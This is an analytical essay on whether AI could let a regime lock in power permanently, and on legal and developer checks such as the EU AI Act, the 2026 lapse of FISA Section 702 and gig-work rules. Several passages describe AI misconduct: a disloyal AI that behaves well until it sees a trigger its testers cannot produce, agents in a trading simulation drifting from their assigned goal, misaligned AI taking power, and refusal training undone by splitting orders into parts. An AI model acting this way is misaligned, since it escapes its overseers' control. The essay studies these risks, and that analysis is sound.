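A regime needs more than a preserved record of its goals to survive. The full text of the 1977 Soviet constitution, for example, has outlasted the Soviet Union. A regime also needs staff who act on its goals, some way to settle what the goals mean, and enough force to carry them out.

Suppose a regime's AI systems must always obey the Party, and the Party splits into two factions. Every copy of the instruction is intact, but it doesn't specify which faction to obey. Any goal that refers to things in the world can become ambiguous in this way as the world changes.

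Learning can also change an AI system's goals without any error in storage or calculation. A system that runs a police force for fifty years has to learn about new crimes, new technology and new people. If its goals are mixed in with the rest of what it knows, as human values seem to be, some of that learning may alter them, and error correction would then preserve the altered goals.

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes several defences. The institution could keep an unused copy of the original system and start it whenever an important decision was unclear. It could start several copies, give each a different summary of the case, and have them compare conclusions. It could also return its working systems to a tested state as often as possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a regime that saves one perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of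 it.

An experiment on current systems suggests one way resets could fail. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put AI agents in charge of a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation and told them to maximise profits. Recent agents mostly kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they were given the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from it, they often drifted too and failed to correct themselves. A fresh copy of a loyal police system would have to read its predecessor's files to take over its cases, and might pick up the predecessor's altered goals from them. A regime with AGI could test for this far more thoroughly than anyone does today, so the experiment is only a warning against relying on resets alone.

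Resets could also work against a regime. Formation Research suggests building regular restarts into AI systems so that none can hold power indefinitely. The effect of a restart presumably depends on who controls it and which version of the system it restores.

As a last resort, an institution could try to avoid new situations altogether. It could forbid its AI systems to think about philosophical questions that might change their values, and then stop technological progress. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the option of complete stagnation as a reason to be especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years. However, a regime that stopped inventing things would risk falling behind any rivals that continued.

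### Whether the AI staff would obey

The second premise requires a solution to the alignment problem, at least for AI of roughly human ability. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do, partly because it wouldn't need superhuman systems. The institution could spend years examining each model, because it could ban any competing AI that was faster or cheaper. It could also accept systems whose values were only close to its own.

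Most of these advantages come after the institution has become dominant. A government racing against other countries has to put AI into its army before fully understanding the technology, and a flaw introduced then could remain after the race ends. The second premise is therefore weaker for a regime that still has to fight for dominance.

Even patient testing could miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it sees a signal its testers cannot produce. The signal might be the two prime factors of a particular enormous number. Finding them could be beyond anyone's ability, but the system could check them instantly by multiplying them together. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests supervising a system whenever it meets an input of this kind, or examining its internal calculations for signs of disloyalty. The paper considers the premises about storage and defence solid, and the premise about faithful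 staff somewhat less certain because nobody can yet identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

Veitch believes autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure because secret police can't frighten a machine into confessing or complying, AI may develop in ways that no regime can predict, and automation will leave more people unemployed and angry. The point about fear seems weak, since a government that can inspect, reset or delete a system has less need to threaten it. Unpredictable behaviour and angry citizens would be much bigger problems for the regime, though citizens' anger would matter mainly while the regime still depended on human police and soldiers.

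But a failure of alignment might not free anyone. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, if AI systems became powerful without becoming obedient, the most likely result is that they would rule in place of the humans who built them.

### Rulers who quarrel or change their minds

Even a ruling group kept in power by loyal staff can split. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could copy his own mind, or train an AI to imitate him closely, and who filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. He writes that such a regime could persist indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. But *AGI and Lock-in* observes that people partly want things for themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Copies of Stalin seem particularly likely to do so, since he purged many of his colleagues. AI systems designed to share one goal would be safer for the regime.

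AI could also help allies who don't trust one another stay together. Coalitions often break up because each member fears that the others will go back on a deal. If the members could jointly design AI systems to enforce their compromise, and give those systems control of the weapons, none of them would need to rely on the others' promises. This could prevent wars between countries, but it could also hold together a group of oligarchs who would otherwise turn on one another.

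A single ruler would have to decide whether to keep the power to change the AI's orders. If he kept it, the regime would be vulnerable only to his own decisions, including any he made while ill or frightened, and to anyone who could take over the state by controlling or impersonating him. If he gave it up, the regime could continue even if he later changed his mind, but he too would be subject to its rule.

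MacAskill thinks a dictator who kept the choice would be less likely than other people to reflect on his values. Moral progress often comes from having to defend one's opinions against people who disagree, and a dictator never has to listen to them.

### The condition of world dominance

The third premise starts from an institution that already has the support of most of the world's economic and military power. Such an institution seems fairly easy to defend, because it could build loyal AI systems that greatly outnumbered everyone else and use some of them to watch for threats.

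*AGI and Lock-in* estimates that renting computing power roughly equal to that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, having a separate AI watch each of eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be $7 trillion a year, or perhaps 6 percent of today's output. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of somewhere between 6 and 300 per decade, so a hundredfold drop could happen within a few decades.

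A dominant institution probably wouldn't need to watch everyone so closely. It would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or escaping into space to found a rival civilisation. *AGI and Lock-in* expresses less certainty about computer security, because an attack on a highly centralised world might do damage everywhere at once.

Nearly all of this depends on achieving dominance first, and Caplan's guesses depend heavily on whether that happens. He gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall during that time, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one.

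Rivalry between societies is also Karnofsky's main doubt in *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post about weaknesses in his argument that events this century could shape the very long-run future. He thinks technology could remove several causes of change, including death, the replacement of one generation by the next, natural disasters and a government's inability to see what is going on, but it seems less likely to remove the threat of attack from outside. Even so, he describes three ways that threat could disappear: one country could use AI to gain a technological lead equivalent to several centuries of progress, the major powers could agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space could turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

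Karnofsky calls his discussion of lock-in thin and says he is far from confident in it. He also warns that continued competition might not keep the future open. If societies fought over resources forever, the hardest-working and most aggressive beings might eventually populate most of the galaxy, which would also be fairly predictable.

A regime could also try to last in one country without ruling the world. MacAskill thinks this could work indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of global power, perhaps because weapons favoured the defender. So far, every period of defensive advantage has ended, as when attackers found ways past castles and trenches. But an advantage that lasted 200 years would be enough for the irreversibility premise. To last that long, a regime needs only to ensure that no outsider is both able and willing to remove it.

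### Whether it would decay without rivals

In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that a world government might decay from within. Large software systems become harder to change as people add to them, because each part comes to depend on many others. Owners eventually discard most of these systems and start again. Legal systems also become more tangled with age, and empires rise and fall. Hanson later added a reference to a 2023 study that found ancient states became more vulnerable as they got older. Competitors replace old firms and old software, but a world government would have no outside competitor to replace it.

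The comparison with ancient states is loose because people ran them and other states could attack them. AI staff might also simplify a tangled system, as the Roman emperor Justinian did with his empire's laws. Some of Hanson's evidence suggests that a decaying organization can survive. Older firms grow more slowly, but they are no more likely to disappear in a given year than young ones. A world government with no rivals might similarly keep power through centuries of bad management, which would make its subjects poorer without freeing them.

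### From possible to probable

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that permanent institutions are feasible, not that they are likely, but it gives some reasons why people might build one. A very rich society could easily afford to. AI might also speed up inventions and wars so much that rulers would need extraordinary stability just to live out their own lives in safety, and once they had it, extending it further might take few additional resources.

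Lock-in could also become more likely over time, because an open society can close in any year but a permanently closed one can't reopen. If the chance of permanent closure were 0.1 percent every year, the cumulative chance would be about 63 percent over 1,000 years. This calculation assumes that the annual chance never falls, although a society that noticed the danger might reduce it. It also assumes that at least one kind of regime is permanent, which is what the three premises are supposed to establish.

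80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 25 percent chance that technology makes indefinite totalitarian rule possible in the next century, a 25 percent chance that somebody then tries to achieve it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. Together, these give a chance of about 0.3 percent. The 5 percent figure is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to fight back. Someone who thought that resistance would usually fail, and put the chance of success at 50 percent, would get about 3 percent overall. All these figures are guesses. They also cover only indefinite rule, and a regime that lasted two centuries should be more likely.

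### What current AI can and cannot do

Some of the abilities in the argument already exist, while others require AGI or something close to it.

| Ability | With AI at the end of 2026 | What a permanent regime would need |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve a model exactly | Yes, while somebody maintains the copies | The same, with machines doing the maintenance |
| Help a government become harder to remove | Yes | Not enough by itself |
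| Keep one goal for decades while learning | No | Reliable alignment and protection against drift |
| Run the army, police and power supply without people | No | AGI with capable robots |
| Keep every rival from intervening | No | World dominance or a lasting defensive advantage |

The case in the second row doesn't depend on very advanced technology. Sania and colleagues found that AI systems helped enable authoritarianism through features such as centralised data, gaps in oversight and too much reliance on automation, which did not require highly accurate or advanced AI. A government could use systems like these to entrench itself now and still be in office when better ones arrive.

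Extreme stability might not require full AGI, either. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, AI well below human ability in some areas could be enough, depending on which abilities were missing.

### What a secure ruler would do with people

If a ruler did become impossible to remove, and no longer needed anyone's work, taxes or obedience, he might have nothing to gain from exploiting people.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a weak party living alongside a much stronger one. The paper is about humanity and AI, but its reasoning also applies to a human ruler with an automated state. If the stronger party doesn't care about the weaker one, the weaker one avoids ending up worse off than before only while the share of resources it needs is smaller than what the stronger party would lose by fighting it and going without its cooperation. Suppose people need 10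 percent of a country's resources. If the ruler would lose 6 percent without their cooperation and another 5 percent by fighting them, he does better to let them have their share. If automation then reduces the first loss to 2 percent, the total falls to 7 percent and he does better to take their share.

Even such a ruler might want some things that only people can supply. Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, received blood transfusions from young Koreans in an attempt to live longer. Others might want human servants, worshippers or sex, and could force people who had no means of refusing to provide them. This would be extreme exploitation, but a ruler can use only so many servants, and one who exploited ten thousand people might have no use for the other eight billion.

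The ruler might neglect those people, or take the land and energy that kept them alive. But making them comfortable could also cost him very little. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, giving everyone $50,000 a year would take less than 4 percent of its output. 80,000 Hours points out that most people could then live better than the very richest do now. A secure ruler would also have less reason to censor or torture people, since autocrats do these things partly to stay in power. If he gained nothing from these people, he would not be exploiting them, but he would still dominate them because he could stop the payments whenever he liked.

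Whether a ruler who no longer needed people would still provide for them depends on his character. MacAskill thinks people who seize that much power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. 80,000 Hours says some might accept power reluctantly, to prevent something worse, but doesn't find this very convincing. It also warns that even well-meaning rulers would have no reason to keep their promises once other people's interests became inconvenient. Cruel rulers have not always been restrained by needing people, either. The Khmer Rouge relied on Cambodians to grow its food, yet it killed about a quarter of the country's population in four years.

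MacAskill expects a future dictator to rule through his subjects' sincere approval, rather than through the terror and constant surveillance people usually imagine. He thinks most future beings will probably be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then fill the world with subjects designed to approve of him. Their approval would not be evidence that he treated them fairly, because he could have made them approve of any treatment. If he also profited from their work, he would be exploiting them, and none of them would ever want it to end.

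Some of those victims might be AI systems. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility of a state that denies rights to AI systems that deserve them and uses them in ways that make them suffer. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that its proposals require repeatedly resetting and testing minds, which would raise severe ethical problems if the minds were human, and that AI systems might matter morally too. If they do, a regime that no longer exploited people might still exploit the AI systems that replaced them.

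## Laws that keep power reversible

Legislators can use four main tools to stop a temporary advantage from becoming permanent, as long as governments and technology companies still rely on officials, judges and suppliers who mostly obey the law.

| Legal tool | How it preserves a way back | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | The institution never gains the ability, so nobody has to take it away | The EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices |
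| Warrant or independent review | An outsider has to approve each use, or can inspect it afterwards | A judge who approves a search |
| Expiry date | The power ends unless legislators vote to keep it | Section 702, an American surveillance law |
| Rights for the people affected | They can find out about a decision, contest it and bargain over the rules | The EU Platform Work Directive |

An expiry date ends an institution's power automatically, and the institution regains it only if somebody votes to restore it. A right of appeal, by contrast, leaves a bad decision in force until somebody appeals.

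### What the EU AI Act bans

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for, not by how capable they are, and bans uses classed as an unacceptable risk. The original eight bans took effect in February 2025.

Several of the bans concern surveillance. Nobody may build a facial-recognition database by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, or use biometric data to infer people's politics, religion or trade-union membership. Police may not use a personality profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime.

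Police also may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Even then, a judge or an independent authority has to approve its use. In an emergency, police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if approval is refused, they must stop and delete everything they obtained. The ban doesn't cover searching recorded footage later, which the Act regulates less strictly.

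Another ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, including their "social or economic situation". It is much narrower than the exploitation premise, because the system must also distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It would not cover the offer to the man in the pit, since nobody manipulates him. The ban might apply to an app that pushed indebted people to gamble, but probably not to one that paid drivers as little as they would accept. The Act might not cover a scheme as simple as Robodebt at all.

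National authorities can fine a company that breaks these bans up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. *The Digital Gorilla* objects that regulating particular uses gives too little weight to who controls the underlying models and infrastructure. A company could obey all the bans and still become the only supplier available to governments.

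The Act is weakest against governments because it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even when a private contractor runs the system. The exemption exists because EU treaties leave national security to each country. But security bodies are also the most able to keep a ruler in office. If the police use the same system for ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use, although each country decides how far regulators can fine its public bodies.

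Hungary tested the Act almost immediately. In March 2025, its parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán, passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify attendees. Civil-liberties groups argued that this broke the AI Act, though it was unclear whether the Hungarian system counted as live recognition. Tens of thousands of people still marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not punish them for attending, probably more because of the size of the crowd than because of the Act.

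### How Section 702 works

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows intelligence agencies to make American phone, email and cloud companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. It is a good test of expiry dates because Congress set one every time it passed or renewed the law, and in 2026 it let the law expire.

For ordinary surveillance under the Act, the government must go to a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and show probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the court instead approves procedures for up to a year at a time, and the agencies can then choose targets themselves. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that these procedures cover how the agencies choose targets, limit the data they keep about Americans, and search what they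 have collected. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to official figures cited in anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The agencies are not allowed to target Americans, but they still collect Americans' messages. Suppose a woman in Ohio emails an engineer in Istanbul who is a target. Her emails go into the database along with his. If an FBI agent later becomes interested in her, he needs a warrant to get those emails from her email company, but he can search the database for her name without one.

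Courts disagree about whether this is constitutional. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court held that searching the database is a separate event from collecting the messages, and must separately satisfy the constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. The case went back to a lower court, which decided that searching for an American requires a warrant, relying on an earlier ruling that police who have lawfully seized a phone still need a warrant to look through it. The surveillance court takes a different view, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to settle the question (*Security Without a Blank Check*, 2026).

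The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The office of the director of national intelligence called the 2025 increase slight, though it was about a third. Searches were still 94 percent lower than in 2022, which suggests that pressure from Congress had an effect. When Congress renewed the law in 2024, it wrote the FBI's approval procedures into the statute. But CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) reports that supporters and critics disagree about how to interpret the numbers.

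AI could make the number of searches less informative. Agents used to need a name or an email address to search, but a language model could summarise everything in the database about a protest movement and mention several Americans whom nobody had searched for. A warrant rule limited to searches by name would not cover this, so the rule would have to apply to any analysis that brings up an American's messages.

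### Why it lapsed in June 2026

An expiry date makes a power much easier to end. The president can veto the repeal of a permanent law, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Stopping the renewal of an expiring law takes 218 representatives, or 41 senators who refuse to let it come to a vote.

Opponents of Section 702 had used this leverage before to get changes. The Congressional Research Service's earlier report, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, notes that Congress has generally amended the law when renewing it. The 2024 renewal set an expiry date of 20 April 2026, which Congress then postponed with short extensions. According to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026), the House passed a three-year renewal in April, but it stalled in the Senate. A group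 of Republicans concerned about privacy would not support any renewal without a warrant requirement.

President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a loyal ally and mortgage official, as temporary director of national intelligence (DNI). Democrats who had been willing to renew Section 702 turned against it. Even the Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, said that nobody needed "a weaponized DNI", as McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR. On 11 June, 19 Republicans and all but seven House Democrats voted against another short extension. The law lapsed the next day, for the first time since Congress passed it in 2008.

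The lapse was partly a response to the warrantless searches and partly a dispute over one appointment. Letting an appointment affect renewal isn't necessarily a flaw in expiry dates, because whether a power is safe to grant depends on who will use it, and the deadline let legislators reconsider when that person changed. But the deadline also gave the president something to bargain with. Five days after the lapse, Trump said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his voter-identification bill.

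### Why the surveillance continued

The surveillance continued after the law expired because the surveillance court had approved the programme in March for another year, and a transition clause keeps existing orders in force until they run out. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants stricter limits on surveillance, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, about nine months after the lapse.

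No court has ruled on whether the programme can continue this way, but there is a close precedent. When an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, a company refused to obey an order issued under it. The surveillance court held that a similar transition clause kept the order in force. The Brennan Center therefore considers the law settled, and says any company that stopped cooperating would risk heavy fines.

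This arrangement lets the government extend its own deadline. If it gets a one-year approval just before a two-year law expires, it can continue surveillance for almost three years. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, objected when the Biden administration sought a new approval during the 2024 renewal debate, because surveillance could then continue even if Congress refused to renew the law. Agencies do need some time to close operations safely, but Congress could allow two months for that instead of nine.

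The delay also weakened the incentive to act. Roll Call reported in July that members of Congress who had warned of disaster before the deadline had moved on to other business. A Republican congressman said of the programme, "sort of dark, it's not really dark". If no legislation passes and the last approval runs out, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target. With as many targets as in 2025, they would need to file over 950 applications a day, so they would have to drop most targets.

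### A weakened watchdog and a secret opinion

An expiry date helps legislators only if they know how the agencies have used the power. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal watchdog, was the main source of independent information on Section 702. It reported in 2023 that agencies had not shown that searching the collected data for Americans' communications was nearly as valuable as the programme overall. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the board can no longer issue new critical oversight reports.

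The court's criticism has also stayed out of public view. In *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, Baratta (2026) writes that the judge who wrote the court's March opinion found serious problems with the tools agencies use to filter messages. The government must publish significant opinions within 180 days, with secrets removed. That deadline passed on 13 September, and in early December the order approving the programme was still unpublished. The public therefore had to follow the debate on renewal without the most recent independent assessment of the agencies' conduct.

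Missing this deadline had no immediate consequence, unlike missing the deadline for renewal. A law could suspend part of the surveillance power whenever a required report was late. The government would then have a strong reason to publish, although Congress would need to include an exception for emergencies.

### The case for renewal and the reform bill

The people who run the Section 702 programme say it is essential. The country's most senior military officers warned that losing it would "significantly impair U.S. security", in a statement quoted in the Senate Republican leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026). Trump credited the programme with helping American forces in Venezuela and Iran. Officials say over 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, and Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) says it has saved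 lives.

Outsiders can't check most of this, and the percentage doesn't show how much of the information the agencies could have obtained another way. Still, access to the messages of nearly 350,000 foreign targets is very likely valuable. Collection continued after the law expired, so the observation by Americans for Responsible Innovation that "the sky has not yet fallen" since then is poor evidence against the programme's value.

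The security argument for collecting foreigners' messages is much stronger than the one for searching them without a warrant for information about Americans. The bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026 would keep the collection programme but require warrants for those searches, except in emergencies. Its supporters argue that if the government has good reason to think an American is involved in a plot, it can usually show probable cause.

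A harder case is an American targeted by foreign hackers. She has done nothing wrong, so an agent who wants to warn her may not be able to show probable cause. He could ask for her consent, but he might need the search to find out who she is. Congress could write a narrow exception for such searches and have someone outside the FBI check how agents use it.

A warrant requirement, the reform bill's main protection, would also cover only Americans. A German whose emails the agencies collect would have neither that protection nor a vote in American elections.

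By early December 2026 Congress had not renewed the law, although three senior officials, including the attorney general, had written in November asking it to. Some members wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, before the new Congress with its Democratic majorities takes over in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee and a supporter of the programme, warning that otherwise "it's going to be a very different 702". *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long fought for a warrant requirement, said he had never felt so close to real reform.

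Attaching the renewal to the defence bill would defeat much of the purpose of an expiry date. Members who opposed warrantless searches would have to vote against the whole defence budget to stop them. On 12 November more than 25 civil-society groups asked Congress not to combine the two. A rule requiring a separate vote on renewals would help, but Congress can waive its own rules.

### Rights over automated decisions

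Workers can also resist exploitation if they know how their employer makes decisions and can act together. The EU's Platform Work Directive is meant to help with both. It covers people who find work through apps, about 43 million in the EU according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) calls it the first EU law to protect gig workers from exploitation.

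The EU's Platform Work Directive requires each member country to pass a law presuming that people are employees if a platform directs and controls their work. This moves the burden of proof from workers to the platform, which can still try to show that the workers are self-employed. Australia's Robodebt scheme did the opposite by making people on benefits disprove their alleged debts.

The directive also regulates algorithmic management, in which software assigns work, sets pay or disciplines people. Most of these rules cover self-employed workers too:

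- The platform must tell workers what its systems monitor and which main factors determine their jobs and pay.
- It can't use software to predict whether workers will organise or strike, or collect data on them when they aren't working.
- A human has to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.
- Workers can demand a written explanation of an important decision and have a human review it.
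- Workers must be able to contact one another privately through the platform.

An Uber driver who suspects that the app is punishing her for refusing jobs could use the first rule to find out whether it is. A human review could correct a mistake in her case. But neither would change a low rate that Uber applied to all drivers. *The Digital Gorilla* similarly criticizes data-protection law for treating harms as violations of one person's rights and leaving little room to contest the overall distribution of power.

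The private channel could matter more than either, because drivers can bargain over the general rate only if they can find one another. In the bargaining model, the channel raises *p*, the probability that people coordinate. The ban on predicting strikes keeps the company from lowering *p* again. But the directive doesn't set a minimum rate or limit the company's share of fares, so drivers would still have to bargain for those. It also doesn't help the British drivers in the Oxford study, because Britain has left the EU.

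Countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and 23 of the 27 missed the deadline, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed laws by 1 December, and about half of the other 24 countries were still debating theirs. Hungary was among the 23, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*.

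Yet no government voted against the directive in 2024, and only Germany abstained. Philipp Dunkel's *Zero for 27* (2026) argues that making law by directive lets any government undo a shared decision by doing nothing. Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country passes its own law, so delay benefits the platforms. The Commission can take late governments to court and ask for fines, but that often takes years.

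A law may still leave gaps. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes German food delivery, where platforms use subcontractors to employ the riders, so a rider may already be an employee, but of a small firm that doesn't control the app. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, has suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher agree that this would help.

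### Deleting data and models

A court can order an institution to delete data it collected illegally. Otherwise the institution could pay a fine and keep what it gained. Deletion also matters when a surveillance power such as Section 702 expires, because expiry doesn't by itself delete the data already collected.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has made some companies delete models as well as the records used to train them, since a model can outlast those records. In a 2021 settlement, it required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had built with customers' pictures without properly getting their consent. In 2023 the commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, and ordered it to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms it had developed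 from them.

Courts will find it harder to order companies to destroy models trained on unlawful data as models become more expensive. If a model cost $500 million to train and one-thousandth of its data was unlawful, a judge might hesitate to have the whole model destroyed, especially if hospitals relied on it. Companies could reduce the problem by training 20 smaller models on separate parts of the data and combining their answers. If one part turned out to be unlawful, they would have to retrain only one of the 20. But the combined system may work less well than a single large model, and developers don't usually build language models this way. Researchers are also working on ways to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, but it is hard to verify that the influence is gone.

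It is also hard to prove that nobody has kept a copy. Clearview AI, an American company, had collected billions of images of faces from the internet. In 2022 France's data-protection authority fined it €20 million and ordered it to delete its data on people in France. The next year the authority added a €5.2 million penalty because Clearview had not shown that it had complied. The authority could not simply send inspectors to the company's offices in New York.

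Deletion can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. The Robodebt inquiry relied on the government's own records, and an agency that had erased them could have hidden what it did. Before a court orders an agency to delete anything, it should have an independent body keep a sealed copy as evidence.

### Explicitly temporary commitments

In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), William MacAskill proposes extending expiry dates beyond surveillance to any major new law or institution, which would end after a fixed period, perhaps 20 years, unless people reauthorised it. He worries that AGI could enforce commitments indefinitely, including ones made before anyone understood their consequences. He thinks temporary commitments are most useful for questions that nobody is wise enough to settle yet, such as what rights AI systems should have, who should own resources in space, and how to govern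 an international project to build AGI.

Thomas Jefferson proposed something similar in 1789. He argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. James Madison replied that this would create dangerous gaps in government and make property insecure, since nobody could rely on a law that was about to end. His objection is strong against Jefferson's proposal, which would apply to all laws, but weaker against MacAskill's, which covers only major new ones.

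MacAskill's best example is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements in 1964. Negotiations on permanent agreements started in 1969, and these took effect in 1973. Other countries were more willing to join an American-led project because they knew they could renegotiate the terms. But Intelsat's members still had bargaining power when they renegotiated. If one country controlled AGI during the interim period of a similar agreement, the others might have little to offer when they tried to renegotiate.

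Twenty years could also be too long if AI greatly speeds up events. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. For example, a law might authorise an AI project until it had used, in total, 20 times as much computing as in its first year. If its annual use doubled every year, it would reach the limit during the fifth year. Someone independent would have to measure the computing, which is harder than measuring time.

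Expiry dates are also a risk in laws that protect people. If the ban on live facial recognition expired every few years, a government could bring the technology back by blocking the ban's renewal. It could also get rid of an independent court or watchdog by letting the law behind it expire. It therefore makes more sense to let powers expire by default and keep protections until somebody votes to repeal them. Some laws contain both, as Section 702 did when it gave agencies a power and limited how they could use it. In June, two senior Republican senators suggested that the government draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap left by the law. Such an order might restore some of the surveillance under rules that Congress had not written.

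### Governments that control the legislature or ignore courts

A government that controls the legislature can legally get around all these laws by repealing a ban, weakening the warrant rule or making a temporary power permanent. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then parliament had no opposition parties left, and it renewed the Act in 1937 and 1939. Hitler extended it himself by decree in 1943.

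An expiry date on a dangerous power works only if legislators can vote against renewal without ending their political careers. Requiring a two-thirds vote for renewal would give the opposition a veto, but it would not have restrained Orbán, whose party held two-thirds of the seats for most of his time in office. A constitution can also divide control between national and regional governments, so that no party can change every rule by winning one election.

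Outside enforcement helps more. In 2024 the EU's highest court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for refusing to follow an earlier ruling on asylum. Orbán's government didn't pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from the EU funds Hungary was due to receive. The Commission could do this because Hungary received a lot of money from the EU. No outside body has similar leverage over the United States or China.

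When a government ignores the courts, judges have no soldiers to enforce their rulings and depend on other people to obey them. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators got into the building and voted to end martial law, the troops withdrew, and Yoon lifted the order within hours. The constitution required him to, but it also mattered that many soldiers had been reluctant to use force.

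Section 702 also depends on people who could refuse, because private companies have to hand over their customers' messages. While the current approval lasts, the surveillance court can hold a company in contempt if it doesn't cooperate. Once the approval expires, customers could sue a company that hands over their messages without another legal basis. That would give the company both a reason and an excuse to refuse, even if the president insisted. Some companies might cooperate anyway to win government contracts or avoid retaliation.

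Clear legal limits can help such people act together. An official or an engineer who thinks an order is wrong may not know whether colleagues agree, but everyone can see that a law expired on a particular date. In the bargaining model, such limits raise *p* in the same way as the drivers' private channel. Vague limits and long transition periods make it easier for each person to assume the order is probably legal.

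Automation would weaken this protection. After the expiry date, everyone would still know that the surveillance had become illegal, but fewer people could stop it.

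## Limits set by AI developers and by wider access

When AI does the work of officials and engineers who might have refused an illegal order, other checks have to replace their refusal. The company that supplies the AI could forbid such uses or train the model to refuse. Other people could also intervene if they found out in time and had good AI of their own. Six such checks can work without a new law, although some would work better with one.

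| Check | What it could stop | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Uses the supplier objects to, including lawful ones | The customer breaks the terms in secret or buys elsewhere |
| Models trained to refuse | Plainly unlawful orders and attempts to seize power | Someone retrains the model, or splits the order into harmless-looking parts |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | A model that secretly serves its developer or a faction | Auditors lack access, or the loyalty is too well hidden |
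| Whistleblower protection | Abuses that only insiders know about | Too few insiders know |
| Several independent suppliers | One company controlling every important system | The government picks the most compliant supplier |
| AI for legislatures and auditors | A government outmatching the people who oversee it | The government cuts off their access |

### Rules that developers write

Customers who pay for an AI model usually have to accept the developer's usage policy, which can be stricter than the law. For example, a developer can forbid a police force from using its model to work out who attends which mosque, even where the law lets the police buy location records from a data broker and analyze them this way.

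Developers can also change their rules at any time. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policy in January 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. By that summer, each had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. A company can have good reasons to help defend a democracy, but a rule it can remove is weak protection against abuses by the company itself.

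### Models that refuse unlawful orders

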